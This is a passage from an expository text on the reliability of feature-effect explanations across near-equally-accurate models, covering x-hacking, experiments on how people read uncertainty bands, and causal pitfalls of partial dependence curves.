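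### The grid that decides which genes appear

Hyperparameter ranges can affect an explanation without noticeably affecting accuracy. Bensmail (2026) studied this in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, using models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Researchers often average each gene's importance over many such models and report the top 50 genes as a "panel" for further study.

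Bensmail trained logistic regressions with 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 random splits of the patients, for 10,000 models in total. The penalty shrinks the coefficients. Accuracy averaged 98.4% and differed by only 0.21 percentage points between strongly and weakly penalised models, but the two groups ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 splits and never for weakly penalised ones. CCK was in the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 2 splits and for weakly penalised ones in 87.

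Bensmail then simulated researchers who each tried ten values of C on ten splits, averaged the results and reported the 50 highest-ranked genes. Bensmail moved the grid of C values and checked two groups of genes: 11 that were consistently in the top 50 only under the strongest penalties, and four that were there only under weak ones.

| Centre of the grid of C values | Strong-penalty genes reported | Weak-penalty genes reported |
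|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 59% |
| 1 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 16% | 100% |

The models in the first and last rows differed in average accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. A researcher might set aside the genes that all the models share, because they are probably already known, and pick the ten best of the rest for laboratory work. On average, the ten genes picked using the grid centred at 0.01 would include only 2.4 of the ten picked using the grid centred at 10.

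The genes may largely be substitutes for one another, like the two practice tests in the students' example. When Bensmail compressed the data into uncorrelated combinations of genes, the separate groups of explanations disappeared. This fits the idea that the genes are largely substitutes but doesn't prove it, because the compression also discarded much of the data.

### Is the average a fair summary?

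Bensmail objects that Rashomon profiles present disagreement between models as uncertainty around one combined explanation. An analyst should first check whether the models share an explanation, because if they don't, the average may not match any of them. Of the 50 simulated researchers who used a typical grid, 43 reported a panel that combined genes from both ends of the penalty scale more fully than any model they had trained.

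In a more extreme case, Bensmail reconstructed a published method for predicting which tumours resist radiation and trained it on 20 resamples of 915 tumours. Two of these models typically shared about nine of their top 50 genes. No gene in the averaged panel was in all 20 lists, and the model closest to the panel had only 23 of its 50 genes. Two models still disagreed about as much when Bensmail computed their explanations on the same patients, so the disagreement came from the models rather than the patients used to explain them.

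The penalty example is less clear-cut because explanations changed gradually with C, and even those from the most different models were positively correlated. The models varied along a scale rather than forming two separate groups. An analyst could look for this pattern in feature-effect curves by colouring each curve by its model's settings. If the curves shift steadily from one side of the band to the other as the penalty increases, their average mainly reflects where the grid was centred.

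An average describes a set of models well when they agree. When Bensmail trained boosting models on the same cancer data and changed only the random seed, the models' explanations had an average similarity of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the same pattern of importance. Apicella and colleagues accept averaging as long as the analyst reports the spread across models or how often each feature ranks near the top.

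PD curves have a further advantage over lists of genes. As with H2O's stacked ensembles, averaging the models' predictions gives a combined model whose PD curve is the average curve. The RMSE of averaged predictions is also never higher than the average RMSE of the individual models:

$$\text{RMSE}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \hat f_k\right) \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \text{RMSE}(\hat f_k) \le 1.05 \times \text{lowest RMSE}$$

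If all the models are within 5% of the best, the combined model is too. The average curve therefore belongs to a model that the analyst could test and use, which is not true of the gene panels. In tests by Cavus and colleagues, the average curve was closer to the true curve than the best model's curve was.

This only partly answers the objection, because in the humidity example the flat average would correctly describe the combined model but still hide the disagreement between the individual models. An analyst who wants one estimate of the true curve has good reason to average, but an analyst who wants to know what the near-best models have in common needs to see their individual curves.

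### Choosing a model for its explanation

If equally accurate models give different explanations, an analyst can train many and report the one with the most convenient explanation. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *X-Hacking*, named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those with significant results. X-hacking need not be deliberate fraud, since an inexperienced analyst may stop at the first model that makes sense to them.

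Sharma and colleagues tested how often such a choice is available. For each of 23 datasets, they trained a random forest with default settings and noted its most important feature. They then ran an AutoML program for an hour to look for more accurate models in which that feature was no longer among the top three. They found none in about a third of the datasets, but in about another third, almost every more accurate model qualified. The more accurate models could also disagree about the direction of an effect. In a heart disease dataset, some linked greater height to higher risk and others to lower risk.

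A longer search looked for models with a particular explanation, covering four features in each dataset. It found no suitable model for 20 of the 92 features. Simulations suggested that some features are harder to manipulate because no other feature carries the same information. When two features share much of their information, a model can shift importance from one to the other without losing accuracy.

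The threshold in these tests was fairly lenient, because a model only had to beat a default forest and could still have been much worse than the best model. Requiring models to perform close to the best one would probably leave fewer to choose from. The researchers show that the practice is feasible, but they give no examples from published work to show that it is common.

They propose three safeguards:

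- **A histogram of explanations.** A reviewer with access to the data trains many reasonable models and checks where the reported explanation falls among theirs. An extreme position is a reason to ask questions, but it isn't proof of selection, because the reviewer's models may not be representative.
- **A check of the code.** Reviewers compare the analysis with its description in the paper and with normal practice in the field.
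- **A plan registered in advance.** The plan has to cover the models and hyperparameters that the AutoML program may try.

### Declaring the set in advance

Like the histogram, a band can show readers whether the reported curve is typical, but only if the analyst fixed the rules for including models before seeing any curves. Every model that meets the rules then counts, including those with inconvenient curves. The analyst can still highlight a favourite, but readers can see that other models produce different curves.

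Without such a commitment, the analyst can choose the set of models to suit a claim, just as they might have chosen a single model. Suppose the analyst wants to claim that average rentals at 25° stay below 310. In the example with six bicycle models, three of the six combinations of tolerance and error measure give a range entirely below 310, while the other three reach 325 or 350. Each combination is easy to defend, and a reader who sees only one band can't tell that the analyst tried the others.

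A useful declaration should name the model families, hyperparameter ranges, seeds, error measure and test rows as well as the tolerance. It should also set a number of models instead of a time limit, so that the band doesn't depend on the computer's speed. The software by Woźnica and colleagues plots the size of the set at different tolerances, so an analyst can choose one without looking at any explanations.

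A declared set of models can still be a poor one. An analyst who already knows the data, or knows which program tends to give varied explanations, can register a plan that favours one result. A plan can also omit an important model family by mistake. Publishing the errors and curves of every trained model, including those that failed to qualify, would let readers redraw the band with another tolerance or any of the published error measures. Someone would still have to train more models to find out what a missing family would have added.

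## Experiments on how people read intervals and bands

Declaring a set of models in advance helps readers only if they understand the resulting band. In *Quantifying Model Uncertainty with AutoML and Rashomon Partial Dependence Profiles*, Cavus and colleagues argue that seeing a range of plausible effects helps people decide how far to trust a model. They did not test this experimentally, and in February 2026 they listed studies of users' decisions, trust and understanding as future work. No such study seems to have appeared since.

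Most of the evidence comes from experiments on related displays, such as error bars and storm forecasts, and on how people take advice from a model. None of these experiments used a feature-effect curve, so applying their results to bands on such curves involves some guesswork.

### What people believe about a 95% interval

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave a paper survey to 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at Dutch universities. The survey described a professor who reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. Participants marked six statements as true or false, with instructions that said all, several or none might be correct. All six were false, meaning that they did not follow from the professor's result.

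| Statement | First-year students who agreed | Master's students who agreed | Researchers who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true mean is above 0 with a probability of at least 95% | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| The true mean equals 0 with a probability below 5% | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The hypothesis that the true mean equals 0 is likely to be wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| The true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 with a probability of 95% | 58% | 50% | 59% |
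| We can be 95% confident that the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| Over many repeated experiments, the true mean would be between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of them | 66% | 79% | 58% |

The correct statement would have been that 95% of the intervals from repeated experiments contain the true mean. The sixth statement sounds similar, but it treats the interval as fixed and the true mean as varying.

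First-year students, who had not yet studied statistical inference, agreed with 3.51 of the six statements on average, and researchers agreed with 3.45. The researchers' self-rated experience had almost no correlation with the number of mistakes they made (0.04). Someone who answered by tossing a coin would agree with three statements on average and reject all six about 1.6% of the time. In the survey, 2% of first-year students and 3% of researchers rejected all six, so the researchers did no better than guessing overall. Their answers were not random, however, since 86% agreed with the third statement.

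Miller and Ulrich objected that people may have interpreted the statements in an unusual but correct way. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) defended the original conclusion in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*. The objection is most plausible for the fifth statement, because "95% confident" can be a loose way of referring to the procedure. It is harder to find a correct reading of the sixth, which more than half of the researchers accepted.

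The survey contained no graph, but a caption that calls a shaded region a "95% confidence interval" would probably prompt the same beliefs. Reading the band as a 95% probability is fair for a Bayesian credible band with sound assumptions, but not for a refit band. A Rashomon profile doesn't support even the statement about repeated samples that is correct for a confidence interval.

Hoekstra and colleagues also cite a 2005 finding by Fidler that students often mistook a confidence interval for a description of the sample, such as the range of the observed scores. Readers of a Rashomon profile would make the equivalent mistake if they thought the band showed the range of the models' curves. In a set of 20 models, the band may contain only about a third of the curves.

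Fidler and Loftus found in 2009 that about 30% of students read an interval containing the value for no effect as evidence of no effect. Such a reader could wrongly conclude that socioeconomic status has no effect in Okoli's schools data, where most of its intervals overlap the grey band even though the curve rises.

### Intervals for an average and for individual outcomes

People can also misjudge the size of an effect when a graph shows only how precisely researchers know an average. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested this in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*. Participants imagined a contest in which the player who slides a boulder further across the ice wins 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slides 104 metres on average, while the opponent's standard boulder slides 100 metres. Slides vary with a standard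 deviation of about 15 metres for both boulders, so the special boulder wins only 57% of the time.

Some participants saw a graph with 95% confidence intervals for the two averages and a vertical axis from 99 to 105 metres. Others saw a graph with 95% prediction intervals, which here contain about 95% of individual slides, and an axis from 70 to 130 metres. There were 1,000 slides per boulder, so the confidence intervals were about 32 times narrower than the prediction intervals.

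Hofman and colleagues recruited 2,400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They excluded 49 who had taken part in a pilot and analysed the 1,743 others who passed an attention check. People who saw confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time, while those who saw prediction intervals thought it would win 67% of the time. The confidence-interval group was willing to pay 80 Ice Dollars to rent it and the prediction-interval group 50, although renting it raises a player's expected winnings by only 17.5. When the caption described both kinds of interval, the difference narrowed, with the groups willing to pay 72 and 54.

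A second experiment, with 1,830 participants after exclusions, added a display of the confidence intervals on the wider axis and an animation of individual slides. Participants also distributed 100 balls over a range of distances to show how they expected each boulder's slides to vary.

| Display | Average payment offered | Expected spread of slides (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 88 | about 11 m |
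| Confidence intervals, wider axis | 70 | about 11 m |
| Prediction intervals | 52 | about 17.5 m |
| Animated slides | 49 | about 17.5 m |
| **Correct value** | **17.5** | **15.3 m** |

The wider axis reduced the payments, but people still greatly underestimated how much the slides varied. For other participants, the special boulder had an advantage of 16 metres instead of four, which raised its true chance of winning from 57% to 76%. Estimates of that chance rose by ten percentage points with prediction intervals or the animation, but by only three with confidence intervals, partly because the estimates with confidence intervals were already so high.

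*Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) describes why prediction intervals and confidence intervals look so different. For the same data, two groups' prediction intervals may be long and overlap while their confidence intervals are short and separate. A large enough sample can make the confidence intervals as short as one likes.

A band on a PD curve resembles the confidence intervals, because each height on the curve is an average. In the bicycle example with 400 days, the band for one fixed model at 25° runs from about 291 to 309 rentals, but the model predicts 150 rentals on a wet day and 350 on a dry one. Someone deciding how many bicycles to put out tomorrow could easily mistake the narrow band for a forecast for that day. Plotting a curve for each row, as Goldstein and colleagues do, would show that the predictions vary, but not how far actual rentals differ from them. A wider axis range would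 probably help too, since a small rise looks large when the axis fits tightly around the curve.

The experiment's questions were about winning a single contest, which depends on how individual slides vary, so the results do not show that prediction intervals are better for every purpose. A city planning its yearly budget needs the average, and Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that replacing confidence intervals with prediction intervals everywhere could remove useful information about how precisely the average is estimated. They did not test whether people who see prediction intervals misjudge that precision.

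Another result suggests that people might confuse variation between individuals with variation between sample averages. According to Hofman and colleagues, a 2018 study by Hullman, Kay and others found that people who saw the results of an experiment greatly overestimated how much its average would vary between samples. People in the other study underestimated how much individuals varied. One would expect both mistakes from people who confuse the two kinds of variation.

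Poor labels make this confusion more likely. In *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, Correll and Gleicher (2014) looked at 46 papers from a visualisation conference that plotted averages, and found unlabelled error bars in 22. In the others, the bars showed standard errors, standard deviations, full ranges or several kinds of interval. Shaded bands on feature-effect curves have the same problem, because a Rashomon profile, a refit interval and a full range can look identical.

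### Hard edges and gradual shading

An error bar ends abruptly, which might encourage people to treat values inside it as possible and values outside it as impossible. Correll and Gleicher tested three alternatives to a bar chart with 95% error bars:

- a box plot, with a box for the 50% interval and lines for the 95% interval
- a gradient plot, which is solid inside the 95% interval and fades out beyond it
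- a violin plot, a shape that is wider where values are more probable

Across three experiments, 240 people recruited through Mechanical Turk each judged 36 graphs of election polls, snowfall forecasts or investment returns. They typically spent about 14 seconds on each graph.

In the first experiment, 96 people saw one average and a red dot marking a possible result. They predicted whether the real result would be higher or lower than the dot and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The expected answer was "higher" when the average was above the dot and "lower" when it was below. In the third experiment, another 96 people compared two averages, such as the poll results of two candidates, and predicted the winner.

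| Chart | One average: expected answer | One average: confidence | Two averages: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar with error bar | 83.2% | 4.86 | 5.21 |
| Box plot | 87.4% | 4.86 | 5.02 |
| Gradient plot | 88.5% | 5.12 | 5.07 |
| Violin plot | 89.2% | 5.06 | 5.02 |

Gradient and violin plots therefore made people more confident in one task and less confident in the other. Correll and Gleicher consider both changes improvements. In the first task, people's answers also improved. In the second, people picked the leading candidate about 95% of the time with every chart, but those who saw bars expected larger victories and were more confident even when the difference was not statistically significant (4.42 against 4.15).

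These differences are small, about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and Correll and Gleicher say their practical effect is hard to determine. With all four charts, people's confidence rose gradually as the evidence for a difference became stronger, with no sudden jump at the usual threshold for significance.

Part of the bar chart's disadvantage came from the bar itself. People thought a red dot inside the bar was more likely than one the same distance from the bar's top but above it. A feature-effect curve has no solid bar beneath it, so this bias should not affect its band. The band still has a hard edge, though, and fading that edge might stop readers from ruling out a curve just beyond it.

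Correll and Gleicher based their shading on the probability distribution for an average. A Bayesian posterior or a set of bootstrap curves could provide a similar basis, but the full range of a Rashomon set has no probabilities attached. Fading the edges of that range would suggest that the outermost models are less likely to be right, which the method does not establish.

The second experiment tested whether text could replace part of the graph. Its 48 participants saw bar charts with the possible result written underneath. When the chart had error bars, participants gave the expected answer 91.6% of the time. When the text gave the margin of error instead, they did so only 62.2% of the time, but their average confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.4. Plotting a curve without its band and giving the band's width in the caption could similarly make readers more confident and less accurate.

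### A widening band or many lines

The width of some bands can mislead readers. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a "cone of uncertainty", which is meant to contain the path of a storm's centre about two-thirds of the time. The cone widens because later positions are harder to predict. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, investigated whether people think the widening means that the storm will grow.

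An earlier experiment had given them reason to suspect this. Ruginski and colleagues asked people how much damage a hurricane would do at a marked location. Some saw one of three versions of the cone, others a single average path, and others an ensemble display, which draws many possible paths as separate lines. People who saw a cone expected more damage at the centre of the path later in the forecast than earlier, while those who saw the ensemble display expected less. People who saw a cone were also more likely to say that the display showed the hurricane getting larger.

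In the first experiment of the 2017 paper, 179 University of Utah students each made 72 judgments about a storm reaching an oil rig. Half of the groups estimated the storm's size and half its wind speed, using either a cone or an ensemble display. Padilla and colleagues conclude that people can mistake the cone's width for the storm's size, and that judgments based on the ensemble's lines better fit the distribution of possible paths.

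In two further experiments, people answered questions about damage using ensemble displays, and they seemed to give too much weight to a single line when they judged a particular point. Lines can also be too crowded to tell apart, as Padilla and colleagues point out.

Both mistakes probably have counterparts on feature-effect plots. In the wine example of Molnar and colleagues, the curves for alcohol content varied most at very low and very high levels, so a band would be widest there. A reader who made the cone mistake would think alcohol had its strongest effect at those levels. Readers may be less likely to make this mistake here than with a hurricane, which can actually grow, but nobody has tested this.

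The mistake with single lines seems easier to make. Someone aged 55 who looks at 20 curves of heart disease risk might pay too much attention to the one with a bump at that age. Someone who wants to know whether the models agree on the general direction of the effect would probably do better with lines than with a band. The storm experiments therefore give some support to plotting individual curves, but less for readers who want to look up one value. Hurricane paths also start at one place and spread out, whereas PD curves can cross repeatedly, which could make them harder to follow.

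### Showing one draw at a time

Animation avoids crowding by showing one possibility at a time. In a hypothetical outcome plot, each frame shows a random draw from a distribution. The boulder experiment used this kind of animation, showing one slide of each boulder per frame at 2.5 frames per second. Viewers could estimate the chance of winning from how often the special boulder went further.

Hofman and colleagues found no clear difference between the animation and static prediction intervals in either payments or estimated chances of winning. Both gave much better results than confidence intervals, but this does not show that movement helps, because both, unlike the confidence intervals, displayed individual slides.

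Earlier results were more favourable to animation. Hullman, Resnick and Adar found in 2015 that people made more accurate estimates from animated draws than from error bars or violin plots, as Hofman and colleagues report. In 2018, Kale and others found that people judged more accurately which model had produced some data when they saw animated draws than when they saw error bars or a static ensemble.

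Hofman and colleagues suggest that the order of their questions may explain the conflict with the 2015 result. Their participants first estimated the chance of winning with the standard boulder, which was obviously 50%. This may have made it clear that the better boulder's chance had to be higher. In the earlier study, more people gave the better option a chance below 50%.

An animated feature-effect plot could show one model's complete curve in each frame. In the humidity example with ten rising and ten falling curves, the line would keep switching direction, so viewers would be unlikely to conclude that humidity makes no difference. They would also see only curves that a model produces.

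Rare curves would take longer to appear. Suppose that 98 curves rise and two fall, and each frame shows one at random. After ten seconds at the speed of the boulder animation, a viewer would have seen 25 frames, with about a 60% chance that none showed a falling curve. A static plot of all 100 curves shows both falling ones immediately, if the lines are clear enough.

### Showing a model that disagrees

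The experiments so far tested how well people understand a display. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested whether disagreement between models makes people less likely to accept a model's mistakes. Their participants judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a support vector machine that was wrong about eight of them.

The 178 participants whose answers counted were divided at random into four groups, each with a different kind of advice:

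- the model's prediction alone
- the prediction and an explanation, which highlighted the words that supported it
- the same prediction and explanation, followed by a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported that one
- the prediction and the words for and against it, all from the first model

Reingold and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of the eight wrong predictions that a participant accepted. People who saw the second model's dissent had lower overreliance than people who saw a single explanation (p < 0.001). They also had lower overreliance than people who saw words for and against from one model (p = 0.009), so the reduction did not come just from more information. The group that saw dissent reported the least trust in the advice. A single explanation did not make people more likely to accept mistakes than the prediction alone, though the researchers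 had expected it to.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues see this as a good result, because people relied less on the model without making more mistakes. But it also means there is no clear evidence that people made better decisions.

The following calculation is not in the paper and assumes that accuracy stayed exactly the same. Someone who rejects two more of the eight wrong predictions gains two correct answers, so they must also reject two more of the 12 right predictions. Rejecting predictions at random would have meant rejecting three right ones for every two wrong ones, so the extra scepticism would have been slightly selective, but not enough to improve accuracy.

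The 20 reviews in the experiment were also unusual, because they all came from the 10% of test reviews on which the two models disagreed. The first model was 87% accurate overall but only 60% accurate on these 20, so people had good reason to doubt it. In everyday use, a second model would disagree much less often than in the experiment. The second model was 79% accurate, which would have been too low for a rule that admits models within 5% of the best score.

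Cavus and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that disagreement encourages more careful decisions, but it supports their band only indirectly. The participants saw a specific opposing answer, with reasons, to a question that had a correct answer. A band combines the models into one shape and does not show what any of them would have predicted. Plotting two or three very different curves, as Kobylińska and colleagues do, is closer to what Reingold and colleagues tested, but a reader of those curves is still trying to understand a general relation and has no individual case to decide. Reingold and colleagues also caution that results from a single task do not show that dissent works in general.

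### Uncertainty and reliance on a model

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier findings on how people respond to AI advice that indicates uncertainty. When AI systems hedged their answers, people were less confident and accepted fewer answers, but they did not become more accurate. They became more cautious about right and wrong answers alike.

The same review describes an experiment with numerical confidence scores. People were more likely to accept recommendations with high scores than those with low scores, as intended. But their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the model had low confidence. A band could have the same limitation, because it is often widest at unusual feature values, where a reader who recognises the warning may have no information that the models lack.

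A warning also has to appear where the model is wrong. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports a small study in which five medical experts classified blood cells with help from a model. Each expert answered nine questions. The model was right with a low uncertainty score in three, wrong with a high score in three, and wrong with a low score in three. Although the experts could see the scores, they agreed with 12 of the 30 wrong predictions.

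When the researchers then added explanations of why the model was uncertain, the experts became more confident in the correct predictions and less confident in the wrong predictions with high uncertainty scores. The study reports no such improvement for wrong predictions with low uncertainty scores, which correspond to a narrow band around the wrong curve, like XGBoost's in the tests by Heiß and colleagues. Five participants are too few to estimate how often experts would miss such an error, but nothing in a display that shows only a narrow band would warn them of it.

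Showing a range can increase people's reliance on a model. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Some participants saw a single alternative value and others saw an interval. Only the intervals significantly increased reliance on the model compared with no explanation, and this effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features from participants. Unlike the bands on a feature-effect curve, these intervals described the model's behaviour, not uncertainty. But a reader who takes a band as extra detail about the model, and not as a sign of disagreement between models, might also trust the model more.

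## Reading published bands in plain words

The three published plots below show two kinds of band. Two are Rashomon profiles from the 2025 paper by Cavus and colleagues, so their bands are intervals for the average curve of the near-best models. The third plot is from a study of anxiety and depression in Brazil, and its band shows the spread of curves from 100 refits of one learner.

### Surface area and heating

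The building data give the heating load, or how much heat a building needs, for simulated buildings. H2O trained 22 models, and four qualified. Cavus and colleagues plot the average of the four curves against the building's total surface area. Predicted heating load is high and steady for small areas, rises sharply at about 650 square metres, then drops steeply and levels off. The band is 0.92 units wide on average, and the best-model coverage rate is 0.9.

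This band is wider than both the average of 0.60 for all features in the same dataset and the best model's typical error of 0.71, although Cavus and colleagues call it narrow. The most useful comparison is with the height of the drop, which a reader can take from the vertical axis. If predictions fall by ten units and the band is less than one unit wide, all four models almost certainly predict a drop.

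A reader may conclude that the four models predict less heating, on average, at large surface areas than at small ones. Several other conclusions would be wrong:

- **"95% of buildings fall inside the band."** The band extends about half a unit to each side of an average. Individual buildings differ in their windows and orientation, and even the best model typically misses a building's heating load by 0.71.
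- **"The true curve has a 95% chance of being inside."** The 95% comes from resampling four models. Nobody has counted how often such bands contain the true curve.
- **"The band is narrow, so surface area must affect heating."** The four models learned from the same buildings and can share the same mistake.
- **"The band widens near 680, so area stops mattering there."** The models disagree more about the level of heating just after the drop, but they can still agree that there is a drop.

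The coverage rate of 0.9 measures only how often the band contains the best model's curve, which already makes up a quarter of the average. It does not mean that the averaged curve is 90% accurate.

### Temperature and forest fires

For the forest-fire data, 21 of the 22 models qualified. Their average curve rises with temperature until about 25° and then becomes more erratic. The best model's curve falls slightly. The band is 6.08 hectares wide on average and contains the best model's curve at only 30% of the grid values.

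The plot shows only that models with nearly equal errors can give different relationships between temperature and the area burned. It doesn't show which curve is right. Cavus and colleagues suggest that the best model may be overconfident or out of line with the others, but it could also be right. A typical member of a 21-model set would have a coverage rate of about 0.3, so the opposite directions of the two curves are better evidence of disagreement than the rate is.

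This band is even less useful as a forecast than the one for buildings. The best model's typical error is 112.5 hectares, about 18 times the band's full width, so a fire officer who expected 95% of fires to fall inside it would nearly always be wrong. The band is also weak evidence of where the true curve lies, because all the models were trained on the same fires.

Cavus and colleagues describe this band as relatively wide. Individual models may still have steep curves that point in different directions, so the width doesn't mean that temperature has no effect. The band also describes an average, and the 21 curves themselves are spread over roughly 28 hectares, so the rise in the average isn't well established just because six hectares is small next to 112.5.

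### Hour of the day and anxiety

*Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* uses questionnaires from more than 34,000 Brazilian adults (34,646 in the text, 34,443 in the table). A university laboratory specialising in public mental health recruited them through its Instagram and Facebook pages between March 2020 and June 2024.

The questionnaire has two questions about anxiety and two about depression. Each asks how often a problem has bothered the person over the last two weeks and is scored from 0 to 3, so the anxiety score runs from 0 to 6. The plots show the predicted probability of an anxiety score above 3. The questionnaire's developers suggest a cut-off of 3 or more, which would raise the share of people who meet the cut-off from 56% to 66%. All the curves depend on the cut-off, but the band does not show how they would change with a different one.

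The researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples of respondents, trained a random forest on each, and computed PD curves for groups such as weekday and weekend respondents. They call the forests a Rashomon set, although they set no limit on the forests' errors. At each hour the band runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the 100 curves, so about 95 of the curves lie inside it.

Predicted anxiety risk peaks sharply between about 1 and 3 a.m. and stays moderately high for the rest of the day. It is higher at weekends at nearly all hours. People with the least education have the highest predicted risk throughout the day. Predicted depression risk also peaks at night, falls towards the morning and rises again through the afternoon and evening.

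A reader may conclude that, in this sample, people who answered in the early hours were more likely to report frequent anxiety, and that the pattern does not depend on a few unusual respondents. The plot does not show that anxiety peaks at 2 a.m., because the hour is when someone filled in the form, while the score covers two weeks. Tired people may describe the same two weeks more gloomily, or the people on social media at 2 a.m. may include many who sleep badly because they are anxious. Either explanation would produce the peak in all 100 forests. To separate them, researchers could ask people to answer at randomly assigned hours.

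The band covers average probabilities, so no respondent's yes-or-no outcome lies inside it. There also isn't a 95% chance that it contains the true curve for Brazilians, because the respondents chose to take part and 84% of them were women. According to the study, this sampling bias is less of a problem for the hour and day, because responses cover all times well. Good coverage provides enough answers from the early hours, but the people who answer then may still differ in other ways from those who answer at noon. With this many respondents, a difference between hours caused entirely by who was awake could still have a narrow band.

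Wide or overlapping bands do not rule out a difference either. Suppose the weekday risk at some hour ranges from 50% to 60% across the 100 forests, and every forest predicts a weekend risk two percentage points higher. The bands, 50–60% and 52–62%, overlap over most of their width despite this consistent difference. Computing the difference within each forest and plotting its band would make the consistency clear.

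### Buildings that cannot exist

The 768 simulated buildings come from only 12 basic shapes, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Energy Efficiency* page. OpenML's copy of the data has 12 different surface areas, so each area belongs to exactly one shape. To compute the PD curve at the smallest area, 515 square metres, the analyst sets the surface area to 515 in every row, including the rows for the other 11 shapes.

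The result can be geometrically impossible. The largest roof in OpenML's summary is 221 square metres. If the floor is the same size, the two take up 442 of the 515 square metres. That leaves 73 for the walls, but the smallest wall area in the data is 245.

These impossible buildings dominate the average. Suppose that the models correctly predict a heating load of 25 for the real buildings with an area of 515, but predict 35 for the altered versions of the other shapes. If the shapes are equally common, the height of the PD curve is

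$$\frac{25 + 11 \times 35}{12} \approx 34.2$$

The models' low error on test data doesn't support the 35, because the test data contain only real buildings. The models might still give similar values there if they extend the patterns in the data in similar ways.

The steep drop near 680 may have a related cause. A building with the largest roof needs a total area of at least 221 + 221 + 245 = 687 square metres. The drop is close to this minimum, so the curve may include some of the effect of a different shape as well as that of surface area. An ALE curve would change the area by smaller steps, but any change to the area alone still produces a building that does not exist. A plot of the average prediction for each of the 12 real shapes would be more informative here.

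Most datasets have less extreme dependence between features, but H2O's guide, *Model Explainability*, states that PD curves assume the plotted feature is independent of the rest. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) add up a model's curves, one for each feature, and check how well the total reproduces the model's predictions for new rows. They prove that PD curves give the best possible total when the features are independent, and that this guarantee fails when the features are dependent. A PD curve can therefore describe the model poorly when features are dependent, regardless of whether the model is right.

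### Measurement errors

If every model learns from the same faulty measurements, agreement between them cannot reveal the fault. Suppose bicycle rentals really rise by 8 per degree, and temperature varies between days with a standard deviation of 6°. The thermometer's random errors have a standard deviation of 3°. If both follow a bell curve and temperature is the only feature, the slope against the recorded temperature is

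$$8 \times \frac{6^2}{6^2 + 3^2} = 6.4$$

Any model that fits the records well will have a slope of about 6.4. With more days of data, a band from refits would narrow around 6.4 and eventually exclude 8. The bands around XGBoost's biased curves behaved the same way, although the bias there came from the learner. Here the bias comes from the thermometer, so a better thermometer would help but another learner would not.

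### When a curve shows cause and effect

People often read a PD curve as a forecast of what would happen if someone changed the feature. For this, the model first has to be accurate for the combinations that the curve averages over. The true PD curve for a feature $X$, with outcome $Y$ and other features $C$, is

$$PD(v) = \sum_{c} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = v,\, C = c]\; P(C = c)$$

Researchers who study causes use the same formula, called back-door adjustment, to calculate the average outcome if everyone's $X$ were $v$. The formula gives the right answer if $C$ accounts for every other path linking the feature to the outcome, such as a shared cause, and contains nothing the feature affects. *h2omlgraph pdp*, Stata's manual page for drawing H2O's plots, credits this condition for PD curves to Zhao and Hastie (2021).

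Suppose a company offers discounts mainly to customers who seem likely to leave. Half its customers have a high need for the product and half have a low need.

| Need for the product | Renew without a discount | Renew with a discount | Share who get a discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 95% | 20% |
| Low | 40% | 50% | 80% |

The discount raises renewal in both groups. But most customers with a discount have a low need, so their overall renewal rate is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%, against 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% for those without one. A model without need as an input will learn these two figures, so its PD curve will fall by 21 points. A hundred accurate models without that input would all show the same fall. If the model includes need, the PD curve gives both groups equal weight and rises from 65% to 72.5%, which is the correct average effect.

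Stata gives a similar example with 10,000 invented customers. In its first boosting model, the predicted chance of renewal fell as the discount grew and rose with the number of bugs a customer reported, although reporting bugs had no real effect on renewal. This model left out two causes, how many bugs each customer encountered and how much they needed the product. When Stata added these causes and removed reported bugs and advertising, the discount curve rose at first and fell only for discounts above 0.25. Both models ranked the training customers perfectly (an AUC of 1), so their fit did not reveal that the first curve was misleading.

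Adding every available column is therefore unsafe. Including reported bugs made the model a worse guide to cause and effect, and a column that lies between cause and outcome can hide part of an effect. If a fire model includes how dry the vegetation is, its temperature curve leaves out any damage that heat does by drying the vegetation. The analyst has to use knowledge of the subject to decide which columns belong in the model, often by drawing a diagram of what affects what.

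The three published plots fall short in different ways. Software calculated the heating in the building data from known inputs, so hidden causes are not much of a concern, but nobody can change a building's surface area while its walls, roof and height stay the same. For the fires, even the direction of the effect differs between models. The questionnaire data have no column for sleep problems, which could affect both when people answer and how anxious they are.

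### The shading on H2O's plot

Software can also shade a curve to show something other than uncertainty. Analytics Vidhya's *Unboxing H2O AutoML Models* (2021) uses H2O to plot customers' predicted chance of leaving a company against how long they have been with it. The tutorial describes the green shading as the confidence interval.

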